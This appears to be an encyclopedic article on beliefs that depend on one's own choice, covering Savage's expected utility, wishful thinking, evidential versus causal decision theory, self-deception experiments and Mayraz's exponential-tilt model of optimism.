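# Beliefs that depend on one's own choice: optimism, wishful thinking and motivated belief in decision theory

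## Acts, states and the assumption that beliefs do not depend on the choice

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are uncertain about the world. In its standard form, a person judges every option using the same probabilities for the things she does not control. Some people do not fit this model. Suppose a factory offers a worker a well-paid job handling solvents. If she turns it down, she goes on thinking the solvents are rather dangerous. If she accepts, a few months later she thinks they are fairly safe and doesn't wear her mask. The solvents are equally poisonous in both cases, and she learns nothing new about them in either. The only difference is her choice, which affects what she would like to be true.

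The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens built a model around a case like this in 1982. Their workers take hazardous jobs for the higher wages and later come to think the jobs safe. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) places the model within the theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes the discomfort people may feel after making a choice. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), however, cite an earlier finding of Viscusi's that workers' perceptions of risk rise with the actual risk of their industry. That finding is consistent with the case of the worker with the solvents. If every worker underestimated the danger of her own job by a third, the workers in the most dangerous plants would still report the most danger. To settle her case, one would have to compare what she believes after taking the job with what she would have believed after refusing it, and nobody can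 observe both.

### The parts of a decision

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and a consequence as anything that may happen to the person. In his example, a cook is making an omelet with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth still in its shell. There are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Savage defines an act as an assignment of one consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences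 in every state are the same act.

Utility measures how good a consequence is for a person, and the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

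Probability, for Savage, is personal. It measures how confident this particular person is that a state is the true one, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Subjective expected utility puts the parts together. Write f for an act, f(s) for its consequence in state s, u for utility and P for the person's probabilities. Then

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey a short list of postulates, she chooses as if she were maximising this quantity, and that her preferences pin down P uniquely.

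The running example is a small bet, called the standard bet. It gains 1 in a good state and loses L in a bad one, both in units of utility, so the payoffs already account for any dislike of risk. Refusing gives 0 in either state. The good state has an unbiased probability of 0.4, which is the probability the person would give it if she had nothing to gain or lose from which state is true. L is 1 unless stated otherwise. An unbiased person then values the bet at 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so she refuses. She would accept only if L were smaller than 2/3, or if something persuaded her that the good state was more likely than not.

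### One probability for every act

The P in the formula is not indexed by the act, so the same 0.4 appears in the sums for taking the bet and for refusing it. This hardly looks like an assumption, because the good state is a fact about the world that the bet cannot affect, and so a belief about it should be the same whichever option is being considered.

Savage needed an assumption like this to infer beliefs from choices. He imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, and offers him a dollar if the one he picks turns out to be good. If the man picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it more likely to be good. The inference works only if the size of the prize doesn't affect which egg the man picks, which Savage made his fourth postulate. Someone who bets on the brown egg for a dollar should also bet on it for a penny. (Savage conceded that a man might not bother to think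 for a penny, and dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.) The idea behind the postulate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "the prize itself does not affect the probability of the events".

A wishful thinker clearly violates that idea, but it is less clear whether he violates the postulate. Suppose that the prospect of a dollar makes whichever egg he is betting on seem more likely to be good, by the same rule for both eggs. The brown egg seemed more likely to be good to begin with, so a bet on it still looks better than a bet on the other egg. He therefore bets on the brown egg for a dollar and for a penny, exactly as an unbiased man would, and his choice between the eggs doesn't show that his probabilities changed with the prize.

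The trouble surfaces when he compares acts that put different amounts at stake. Set beside the standard bet a gentler one, which also gains 1 in the good state but loses only 0.5 in the bad state. The gentler bet is never worse and sometimes better. With a single P, the difference in value between any two acts f and g is

U(f) − U(g) = Σ P(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))],

so an act that pays at least as well in every state can never come out behind. Now let the belief follow the bet. The harsher bet gives the person more reason to hope for the good state, since 2 units separate her best and worst results there, against 1.5 for the gentler one. Say that she puts the good state at 0.83 when she looks at the harsher bet and at 0.75 when she looks at the gentler. The harsher bet is then worth 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 to her, and the gentler 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. She prefers the bet that is worse in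 one state and better in none. Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, an economist's model of beliefs that depend on payoffs, allows for exactly this kind of reversal.

It is worth seeing where the error enters. With a separate probability for each act, the difference between the two values splits into two sums:

Σ P_f(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))] + Σ [P_f(s) − P_g(s)] × u(g(s)).

With f as the harsher bet and g as the gentler, the first sum is −0.085, which correctly reflects f's heavier loss. The second is +0.12. It comes entirely from the change in her beliefs about the world between the two valuations, and it outweighs the first. So an act-dependent belief breaks Savage's theory even though the act has no effect on the state. Bracha and Brown (2010), in *Affective Decision Making*, conclude more generally that optimism bias conflicts with any theory that keeps the weights on outcomes independent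 of the payoffs. They say this covers both expected utility and prospect theory, the best-known attempt to describe how people actually handle risk.

### Why a probability might vary with the act

Wishing is only one reason why a person's probability for a state might differ between acts, and the other two are respectable.

The act may cause the state. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking might list the states by how long she will live, and her choice then changes their probabilities, as it should. Savage's formula goes wrong here because the states are badly drawn, and the usual repair is to redraw them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replacing her lifespan with her body's propensity to react to smoke in one way or another, which does not depend on whether she smokes. In the worker's case, "the solvent is harmful at the doses found in this plant" is a good state,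 but "I fall ill" is a poor one because wearing a mask affects it. As the encyclopedia also points out, drawing the states properly requires already knowing which of them the person regards as independent of her acts, although her beliefs are what Savage hoped to discover.

An act may also be evidence about the state without causing it. Suppose the worker once read a safety report on the solvent but has forgotten what it said. She notices that she is inclined to accept the job, and infers that the report must have been reassuring. Her accepting is then evidence that the solvent is safe, though it has no effect on the solvent. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory that takes such evidence into account. He replaces P(s) with P(s | f), the probability of the state given that she performs the act, so the value of an act becomes Σ P(s | f) × u(f(s)). In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum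 presents this as an improvement on Savage because it covers acts and states that are not independent. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person should choose by such evidence when the act cannot influence the state. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of one's choice.

Finally, the person may want the state to be true. A belief is motivated when her wants, as well as her evidence, help shape it. It is wishful thinking when it raises the probability of the states in which she does well. A pessimist instead shifts probability towards the states in which she does badly.

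Jeffrey's formula works the same way whether a probability of 0.6 comes from wishful thinking or from evidence, so the numbers alone do not show which is at work. The similarity goes further in *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz 2011), which has the same title as the 2008 paper but a different model of choice. Its equation for turning unbiased beliefs into biased ones has the same form as Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, with the payoff in a state in place of the evidence. Optimists in this model behave as if they had been told that Nature picked the state to suit them.

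A colleague's reaction helps to tell the cases apart. If the worker's acceptance is a clue to what the report contained, a colleague who knows as much as she does and watches her accept should also worry less about the solvent. If the worker merely wants the solvent to be safe, her colleague has no reason to worry less, and the worker herself would not have worried less if someone else had taken the job.

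### The world and one's own ability

The worker might be optimistic about the solvent ("this stuff is milder than they say") or about herself ("I never spill anything"). Kovach (2020), in *Twisting the truth*, separates the two. Optimism about one's own performance or ability is overconfidence, while he uses "wishful thinking" for optimism about events that the person does not control. Economists have written a great deal about overconfidence but much less about wishful thinking.

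Mayraz's 2011 paper treats overconfidence as a special case of wishful thinking, and since both are flattering to the person who holds them, they may well come from the same psychological process. Separating the two is still useful for decision theory, because beliefs about one's own ability can have legitimate reasons behind them. Confidence may change how hard a person tries, and so change the outcome. A person may also know things about herself that the statistics leave out. Bracha and Brown give the examples of a young woman in a bar who thinks she will be safe to drive home and an entrepreneur who is sure she will succeed where others failed. They acknowledge that each may have good grounds for thinking that the general frequencies do not apply to her.

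The same paper cites figures for start-ups: 68 per cent of entrepreneurs think their company is more likely to succeed than similar companies, while only half of start-ups survive beyond three years. This is suggestive, but the first figure is about rank and the second about survival, and some of the 68 per cent are presumably right. Wishful thinking is much easier to isolate in a bet on an event that nobody involved can influence and about which everyone has the same information, which is why the standard bet takes that form.

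### Which act the belief follows

"Her belief depends on her act" is ambiguous, because the belief might depend on any of several acts. The formal models differ mainly in which act this is, and that difference matters more than the exact formula for the bias.

In one group of models, beliefs depend on what the person already holds before she chooses. In Mayraz's 2011 version, the decision maker's existing interests bias her beliefs, and she judges all the new options by those same beliefs. He illustrates this with a well-known study in which people betting on horses grew more confident in their horse once they had committed to the bet, which gave them an interest in the result. Kovach has a similar model, with the example of a buyer who prefers an electric car to a petrol one. A similar buyer who has just inherited shares in an oil company prefers the petrol car, because owning the shares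 makes her think new environmental rules are less likely. She chooses it even though the electric car would have been a mild hedge against the shares losing value.

In *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2024) give the decision maker a separate belief for each possible action. Each belief balances how pleasant it is against how far it strays from her prior. She may think rain unlikely when she considers a picnic but not when she considers an afternoon indoors. Burgh and Melo accept that these beliefs can contradict one another.

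The belief may also depend on the act she finally chooses. Mayraz's 2008 model works this way, with the picnic as its example. An optimist who resolves to go has a stake in the weather and becomes surer of sunshine, which makes going look even better. If she resolves to stay at home, she has no stake in the weather and so no temptation to revise the forecast, and staying in can look right as well. Mayraz calls each of these a choice equilibrium. It could more plainly be called a self-supporting choice, because it is best according to the beliefs that making it produces.

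The standard bet shows how much these versions differ. Suppose an optimist's probability for the good state rises from 0.4 to 0.6 whenever the act her belief follows pays better in that state. At 0.6, the bet is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Her belief follows | Probability when she judges taking the bet | Probability when she judges refusing | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| the act already held, and she holds nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | refuses |
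| the act already held, and it already pays in the good state | 0.6 | 0.6 | takes the bet |
| the option she is considering | 0.6 | 0.4 | takes the bet |
| the act she finally chooses | 0.6 if she settles on taking, 0.4 if she settles on refusing | the same | either one is self-supporting |

So the same person, with the same bias, refuses the bet, accepts it, or could do either, depending on which act her beliefs follow. Someone who saw her refuse could not conclude that she was unbiased without knowing which act that was.

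A pessimist whose beliefs follow her final choice may be unable to settle on either option. If the loss is cut to 0.5, the bet is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 at the unbiased probability of 0.4. If she settles on refusing, her probability stays at 0.4 and the bet looks better than refusing. If she settles on betting, her probability falls to 0.3, the bet is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, and she wishes she had refused. Mayraz compares this to the indecision of people with depression, who tend to find each option wrong as soon as they consider it. The comparison is only suggestive, and it depends on beliefs following the final choice. A pessimist whose beliefs follow what she already holds does not have this problem, because her beliefs do not change while she decides.

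## When an act is evidence about the state, and when it only feels like it

When an act is evidence about a state it does not affect, something else must link the two. For the worker with the solvent, the link was the forgotten safety report. It could also be a gene, a hormone, or someone else's forecast of what she would do.

One version of the standard bet has such a link. In it, the good state is that she carries an inherited trait that makes people fonder of gambling. Of every 100 people in her position, 40 carry the trait, and 30 of those take the bet. Of the 60 who lack it, only 20 do. Before she has any idea what she will do, she should give the good state a probability of 0.4. Once she knows she has taken the bet, she should raise it to 0.6, because 30 of the 50 takers carry the trait. If she refuses, she should lower it to 0.2, because only 10 of the 50 refusers carry it. The bet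 doesn't alter her genes, and someone who dreaded having the trait should revise her belief in the same way. The optimist reached the same probability of 0.6 by wishing.

A real medical case with a common cause appears in the Stanford University News Service's account of a colloquium on self-deception. Researchers had found more heart disease among balding men. The philosopher Kent Bach pointed out that nobody thought baldness harmed the heart, and that one theory traced both conditions to male hormones. Even so, Bach suspected that the correlation would lead some men who had never minded being bald to start using Rogaine, a baldness treatment.

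A man who took hair regrown with a drug as good news about his heart would be making a mistake about evidence. Natural hair is a clue to a man's hormones, but regrown hair is not. Buying the drug is, if anything, a bad sign for his heart, since the buyers are mostly balding men. But the buyer learns nothing from the purchase, because he already knows he is balding.

### Two rules for choosing

The philosophers' dispute about whether to base choices on such evidence goes back to 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

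In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. The contents of the boxes are fixed before she chooses, so her choice cannot change them.

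The two rules differ only in the probability they use:

Evidential decision theory: V(f) = Σ P(s | f) × u(f(s))

Causal decision theory: U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

The evidential rule is Jeffrey's. The causal rule uses a probability that the act does not alter, and its formula is the same as Savage's when the agent cannot influence the states.

If utility is counted in dollars, then by the evidential rule taking the closed box alone is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000, so she should take one box. For the causal rule, let p be her probability that the million is there. The closed box alone is worth p × 1,000,000, and both boxes are worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

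The rules can also disagree about the bet on the inherited trait. By the evidential rule, the bet is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she should accept. By the causal rule, with the probability of the trait at 0.4, it is worth −0.2, so she should refuse. But the causal rule has a difficulty here that it doesn't have in Newcomb's problem, because her probability is 0.4 only while she has no idea what she will do. Once she decides to bet, that decision is part of her evidence, so her probability rises to 0.6 and the causal rule also favors betting. If she decides to refuse, her probability falls to 0.2, the bet is worth −0.6, and the causal rule favors refusing. Causal decision theorists disagree about which of these probabilities she should use. Both choices are self-supporting, as going on the picnic and staying at home were for Mayraz's optimist. But this person isn't wishing for anything, so self-supporting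 choices are not, on their own, a sign of motivated belief.

### Acting to get good news

Critics of the evidential rule usually object that it leads people to arrange good news for themselves instead of good outcomes, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news. The person takes the bet because people who take it tend to have the trait, although taking it cannot give her the trait. By similar reasoning, she might avoid doctors because people who visit them are more often ill.

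One of the two main replies from defenders of the rule is that people who follow it end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. Causal decision theorists answer that most of the second group never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had in effect rewarded people in advance for being the sort who take one box. They add that for everyone, including the winners, taking both boxes would have yielded $1,000 more than taking one.

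The other reply, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, is that the rule doesn't give the bad advice in the first place. An inherited trait has to influence her choice through something, most likely a taste for the bet, and she can notice that taste before she decides. Say that 60 in every 100 people with the taste carry the trait. Once she notices the taste, she should put the probability that she carries the trait at 0.6, and taking or refusing the bet gives her no further evidence. She is in the same position as the man who has looked in the mirror. P(s | f) is now the same for both acts, so the two rules agree.

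This works well for ordinary medical cases, where people can usually tell what they are inclined to do. It doesn't help if the cause acts through something the person can't detect, which may be what Newcomb's predictor relies on.

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who organised the Stanford colloquium, is more sympathetic to acting for the sake of a sign. In the News Service's account, he uses Max Weber's example of the Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen the saved at birth but worked as hard at good deeds as Catholics did, because good deeds were a sign of having been chosen. Dupuy thinks this may be as valid a form of rationality as planning for effects, especially for people who cannot know the causes of what will happen to them. However, a Calvinist who does good deeds in order to see the sign has a reason to doubt that those deeds are evidence of having been chosen.

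### Cold water and votes

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked for this behaviour in the laboratory. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it, then again after some exercise. Before the second attempt, the experimenters gave them invented information about the heart. All of them heard that there are two types of heart, and that people with one type live longer and have less heart disease. Half also heard that people with this healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, while the other half heard that they tolerate it worse.

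On the second attempt, most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was healthy. Those who saw endurance as a good sign bore the cold water longer, and the others pulled out sooner. Exercise or practice might well change how long a person can bear cold water, but neither would change it in opposite directions for the two groups.

The experimenters then asked the students whether they had changed their time on purpose. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 denied it and 9 admitted it, and several of those 9 said that the water had changed temperature. Sixty per cent of those who denied it thought they had the healthy type of heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted it. The comparison is fragile, since 20 per cent of nine people is about two, but it fits the logic of the situation. The time is informative only if it shows what the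 student can naturally stand. If she knows she held on for an extra ten seconds to get a good result, the extra time is evidence of how much she wanted that result. Tversky told the Stanford colloquium that denying the attempt to oneself was "an essential step" towards concluding that one is healthy.

The students were therefore not simply following the evidential rule. Someone who followed that rule and knew she was trying to last longer would see that a longer time wasn't good news, and she could have stopped sooner. For the longer time to seem like good news, the deniers had to try and also believe that they had not tried.

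Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the participants believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance and, without being aware of it, also believed that they had. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that they tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he doesn't think the hidden second belief is needed to explain what they did. In his view, it is enough that they wanted a long life and thought a change in tolerance would be evidence of one. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

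Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, object that this requires motivation to do a great deal. To shift her tolerance, something in the student has to register what it would naturally have been. Her desire is then producing the evidence as well as biasing how she interprets it. This is a good point about how much the desire has to do, but it doesn't quite establish the second belief, because people can react to things without having beliefs about them. Mele says much the same about an earlier experiment in which people failed to recognise recordings of their own voices although their skin responded as if they had.

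Later work suggests that the deniers exploited real uncertainty about their own behaviour. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, propose that people divide their belief between two explanations of an action, that they chose it freely and that something outside their control caused it. They can then shift their belief towards whichever explanation suits them. In the first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when tolerance was supposedly a sign of how good their skin would be in future, but their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction.

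If people need this uncertainty to deceive themselves, removing it should stop the self-deception. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer ran four experiments in which people were told to track dots on a screen as fast as possible and learned that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

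Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, with 315 undergraduates, was about voting. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of anonymous notes by graduate students, participants read about an imaginary country where two parties have 4 million supporters each and another 4 million voters are independent. Some read a theory that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the better turnout would win. A single ballot adds one vote in either case. But under the second theory, a participant who votes can take her decision as a sign that people like her are voting too, and that her party is therefore winning. Participants who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote.

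The voting result is weaker evidence than the cold-water result, because saying that one would vote in an imaginary country takes no effort, whereas keeping an arm in cold water hurts. According to Wikisum, the students who read the second theory were also more likely to think that their own decision would affect other supporters. Some of them may therefore have been mistaken about causes, and a person with that mistaken belief should vote under the causal rule too.

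### Self-signalling

Bodner and Prelec proposed a model of such behaviour in 1995. They called it self-signalling, because the person's actions send signals to herself. It applies to a characteristic that matters to her, that she cannot observe by looking inward, and that her actions may reveal. In the form that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give, with a constant left out, the value of an action x is

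V(x) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x).

Here θ is the hidden characteristic, such as sensitivity to cold, and θ° is its true value. The first term is the ordinary utility of the action, which in the experiment is mostly pain. In the second term, v(θ) is how glad she would be to learn that the characteristic has the value θ, p(θ | x) is the probability she infers for that value from having done x, and λ is how much such news matters to her. Bodner and Prelec call the second term diagnostic utility.

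Bodner and Prelec's formula uses a conditional probability, as Jeffrey's evidential formula does, but to weight the student's relief at the news rather than the long life itself. Holding on cannot bring about a long life, but it does cause the relief, which she feels straight away, so a follower of the causal rule could count it too. She would be enduring pain for comfort, and one might object that the comfort is false, but she need not have confused a sign with a cause.

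How much comfort she gets from holding on depends on whether she recognizes that she may be doing it for the comfort. Suppose she has the bad type of heart but doesn't know it, and thinks the two types are equally likely. Learning that her heart is good would be worth 1 to her, learning that it is bad would be worth 0, and λ is 1. People with the good heart hold on easily. People with the bad heart can hold on too, but the extra pain lowers their payoff by 0.3.

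If she takes her actions at face value, ignoring the possibility that she acted to get the good news, then holding on convinces her that her heart is good. Holding on is therefore worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and letting go is worth 0, so she holds on and feels fine.

Now suppose she fully understands what she is doing. She knows that people with either type of heart would hold on, so holding on is no evidence about which type she has, and her odds stay even. Holding on is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Letting go is still worth 0, because only someone with the bad heart would do it. She therefore still holds on, even though she loses 0.3 by doing so and remains exactly as uncertain as she was at the start.

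In the model's second and most interesting result, a good sign becomes worthless once people see through it, but a bad sign remains convincing, and people will make sacrifices to avoid it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a student who has made little progress on her dissertation for years. If she announces that she will finish on time, nobody, including her, has much reason to believe it. If she announced that she wouldn't, it would be quite convincing. Tversky and Quattrone saw the same asymmetry in the Calvinist, for whom a single sin was enough to show that he was not among the chosen. *A Response to Prelec* discusses this case and that of a former smoker considering just one cigarette. She would enjoy it, but smoking it would be bad news about what sort of person she is.

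Self-signalling and wishful thinking both start from a desire. In Mayraz's models of wishful thinking the desire changes the belief directly, whereas in Bodner and Prelec's models of self-signalling it changes the action, and the person infers the belief from that action. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend self-signalling beyond beliefs about oneself, to which it seems limited, by treating a person's own reading of the evidence as the hidden characteristic that the action reveals. They tested this idea with paid judgements. For example, a husband who is unsure what to make of his wife's late evenings may declare that he trusts her, and conclude from his own words that the signs must have looked innocent to him.

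### Two tests

The comparison with the worker's colleague works as a general test of whether an act is evidence about the state, provided that the observer knows everything the person knew before choosing and has nothing at stake. Hearing about the act should change the observer's belief as much as the person's own if the act is evidence, and not at all if it isn't.

One can also reverse the payoffs and leave the evidence alone, so that the bet gains 1 in the bad state and loses 1 in the good one. The inherited trait makes people fonder of betting in general, so taking the reversed bet is still a sign of the trait, even though the trait is now unwelcome. A wishful thinker's belief would instead shift toward the bad state. Her optimism had raised the odds of the good state from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. If the same bias now divides the original odds by 2.25, her probability of the good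 state falls to about 0.23.

| Reason her belief changes | Her probability of the good state after taking the standard bet | The observer's | Her probability of the good state after taking the reversed bet | The observer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trait also makes people bet | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| She wants to win | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.4 |
| She is drawing on a forgotten report | 0.6 | 0.6 | below 0.4 | below 0.4 |

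The last row shows why both tests are worth using. In this case a forgotten report, like the worker's, influences which bets appeal to her. The report was probably encouraging if she accepts the standard bet, and discouraging if she accepts the reversed one. Reversing the payoffs therefore changes what her acceptance is evidence of, so her belief reverses even though she isn't biased. The observer's belief reverses too, which shows that she isn't thinking wishfully.

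In the observer test, an observer who knows less than the person acting may be right to shift more. Someone who hears that a man has bought Rogaine learns that he is probably balding, which is some reason to worry about his heart, but the man already knew about his hair. It is more suspicious when the person shifts further than the observer, although while deciding she may have noticed something the observer cannot see. In the cold-water experiment, an observer who knew only how long a student had held on might conclude that her heart was good. An observer who also knew that she had just heard which result was healthy would suspect that she was trying to get it. If the student was one of the deniers who thought their hearts were healthy, she gave too little weight to what she had heard.

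The same experiment comes close to reversing the payoffs. The state, having the kind of heart that raises tolerance after exercise, was good news for one group and bad news for the other, and the link between tolerance and the heart was the same for both. But the students also changed how long they held on, so the two groups ended up with different evidence about themselves. Isolating the effect of desire on belief would require comparing students from the two groups whose tolerance had changed by the same amount.

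An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by assigning stakes at random instead of letting people choose them. If a coin toss decides who holds the standard bet and who holds the reversed one, the bet a person holds is not evidence of anything. If the two groups are large enough and have seen the same facts but still disagree about the state, the difference comes from what they stand to gain.

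## Beliefs shaped by a stake already held

Assigning stakes at random can show that wanting something affects what people believe. Predicting how large the effect will be takes a formula, and Mayraz's 2011 model has a simple one. Write h for the act a person already holds, p for her unbiased probabilities and P_h for the probabilities she ends up with. Then

P_h(s) = p(s) × e^(k × u(h(s))) ÷ Σ p(t) × e^(k × u(h(t))),

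where the sum runs over all the states t. To apply it, multiply the unbiased probability of each state by e raised to k times the utility she will get there, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This operation is an exponential tilt. The constant k is her coefficient of optimism: positive for an optimist, negative for a pessimist and zero for someone unbiased. In every other respect she behaves as Savage would expect. She judges all her new options by the same P_h and picks the one with the highest expected utility.

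Suppose two sisters both have a coefficient of 1, and an uncle leaves the standard bet to the elder. Her weights are 0.4 × e = 1.09 for the good state and 0.6 ÷ e = 0.22 for the bad state, so her probability for the good state is 1.09 ÷ 1.31, or 0.83. If someone offers her a second copy of the bet, she values it at 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66 and takes it. Holding both copies raises her probability to 0.97, so she would value a third even more. The younger sister holds nothing, so her payoff is the same in both states, the tilt has no effect, and her probability stays at 0.4. She values the bet at −0.2 and refuses it.

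The sisters are equally optimistic, so optimism in this model is not a general taste for gambling. It doesn't make the elder sister like every bet, either. The reversed bet, which gains 1 in the bad state and loses 1 in the good one, would cancel her inheritance exactly and leave her with 0 for certain. An unbiased heir would accept it, since her inherited bet is worth −0.2, but the elder sister values the reversed bet at −0.66 and turns it down.

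The formula is easier to read when it compares two states:

ln[P_h(s) ÷ P_h(t)] = ln[p(s) ÷ p(t)] + k × [u(h(s)) − u(h(t))].

The log-odds between two states equal the unbiased log-odds plus a coefficient k times the difference in payoff. In the standard bet the payoffs differ by 2 units, so a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The milder optimist of the earlier examples, whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.6, has a coefficient of about 0.41. The coefficient depends on the unit of utility. If the unit were half as large, every payoff would double and k would have to halve to describe the same person, so a coefficient of 1 is neither high nor low in itself.

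### Four conditions

Mayraz sets four conditions on how beliefs respond to stakes and proves that only exponential tilts satisfy them all. The conditions are easiest to follow with an example in which a person has some bets on a race between three horses, A, B and C.

The first condition, absolute continuity, means that a stake never makes her believe in something she has ruled out, or doubt something she is certain of. If C has gone lame and won't run, no bet on C will make her believe it can win. Under the second, consequentialism, if her winnings on C go up, she may change her mind about C's chances, but not about the odds of A against B. Under shift-invariance, giving her the same extra utility whichever horse wins doesn't change her beliefs, because she has no more reason than before to prefer one result to another. Continuity means that a tiny change in her bets makes only a tiny change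 in her beliefs.

The proof starts from absolute continuity, which means that each biased probability is the unbiased one multiplied by some factor. By consequentialism, the factor for A depends only on what she gets if A wins. Shift-invariance implies that her beliefs stay unbiased when she gets the same whichever horse wins, so all the horses must share one rule for turning payoffs into factors. It also implies that raising a payoff from 1 to 2 changes the odds by the same ratio as raising it from 0 to 1, so raising it from 0 to 2 changes them by the square of that ratio. Because adding to a payoff multiplies the odds in this way, the rule is exponential for payoffs that are fractions, and continuity extends it to all other payoffs.

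The theorem needs at least three events that she thinks possible. With only two, consequentialism is empty, because changing the payoff in one event leaves no other pair whose odds could stay fixed. Mayraz gives an example of a rule that meets all four conditions in this case. It multiplies the weight of one event by 1 plus the square of the payoff difference and leaves the other weight alone. In the standard bet, it multiplies the good state's weight of 0.4 by 5, which gives a probability of 0.77. It gives the same probability for someone who holds the reversed bet and loses in the good state, since squaring removes the sign. Someone who follows this rule is therefore neither an optimist nor a pessimist. The standard bet has only two states, so the theorem's formula applies to it only because its holder also has stakes and beliefs about other things.

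The conditions determine the form of the bias, but its direction depends on k, so people need not be optimistic. In his 2008 paper, Mayraz says shift-invariance is perhaps the most controversial condition. Someone could easily violate it, for example by indulging in hope only when the outcome would change her life. Mayraz shows that a much weaker condition gives nearly the same formula, with the payoffs replaced by some increasing function of them.

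### Payoffs that act like evidence

Bayes' rule also adds a term to the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times as likely the evidence is in one state as in the other. The tilt adds the difference in payoff instead. The elder sister treats her inheritance as if it were a test result 7.4 times as likely in the good state as in the bad.

Real evidence adds to this. If she reads a report that is twice as likely in the good state as in the bad one, her odds on the good state double, just as her sister's do. Someone who watched only how the sisters react to news would find nothing wrong with either of them, because the elder's bias is in her starting odds.

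News can have odder effects when a person is also unsure what her stake is. In an example from Mayraz's 2011 paper, a manager working on a merger doesn't know whether it will succeed or whether it matters for her promotion. The two questions are unrelated, and each of the four combinations has an unbiased probability of 1/4. She gets 1 if the merger matters and succeeds, −1 if it matters and fails, and 0 if it doesn't matter. With a coefficient of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the tilt doubles the weight of the best combination and halves that of the worst, so she thinks the merger has a 2/3 chance of success. If she learns that it matters for her promotion, this rises to 4/5, although the news has no bearing on whether the merger will succeed. If she learns instead that the merger has failed, her probability that it mattered falls from 5/9 to 1/3. This looks like sour grapes to her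 colleagues, but she has applied Bayes' rule correctly to her tilted beliefs.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) doubts that people believe Nature favours them. He suggests instead that how desirable they judge something to be influences how likely they judge it to be, without their noticing. He limits the model to matters of judgement, since people don't think a coin is more likely to land heads because they have bet on it.

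By contrast, *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking Are Compatible* treats the process as actual learning. In its model, people who set themselves a goal receive private information in the form of feelings, which tend to favour conclusions that suit the goal. Two groups that began with the same beliefs can then draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence by proper Bayesian reasoning. The observer test could distinguish the two accounts. If feelings carry information, an observer who knew what the person felt should move some way towards her view, whereas in Mayraz's account the observer has nothing to learn.

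### Exposure and uncertainty

Many stakes are a matter of degree, like those of a shareholder who gains a little more with every rise in the price. Suppose her unbiased forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and her utility rises by a for each pound on the price. The tilt multiplies the bell curve by e^(k × a × x), and completing the square gives

e^(−(x − μ)² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(k × a × x) ∝ e^(−(x − μ − k × a × σ²)² ÷ 2σ²).

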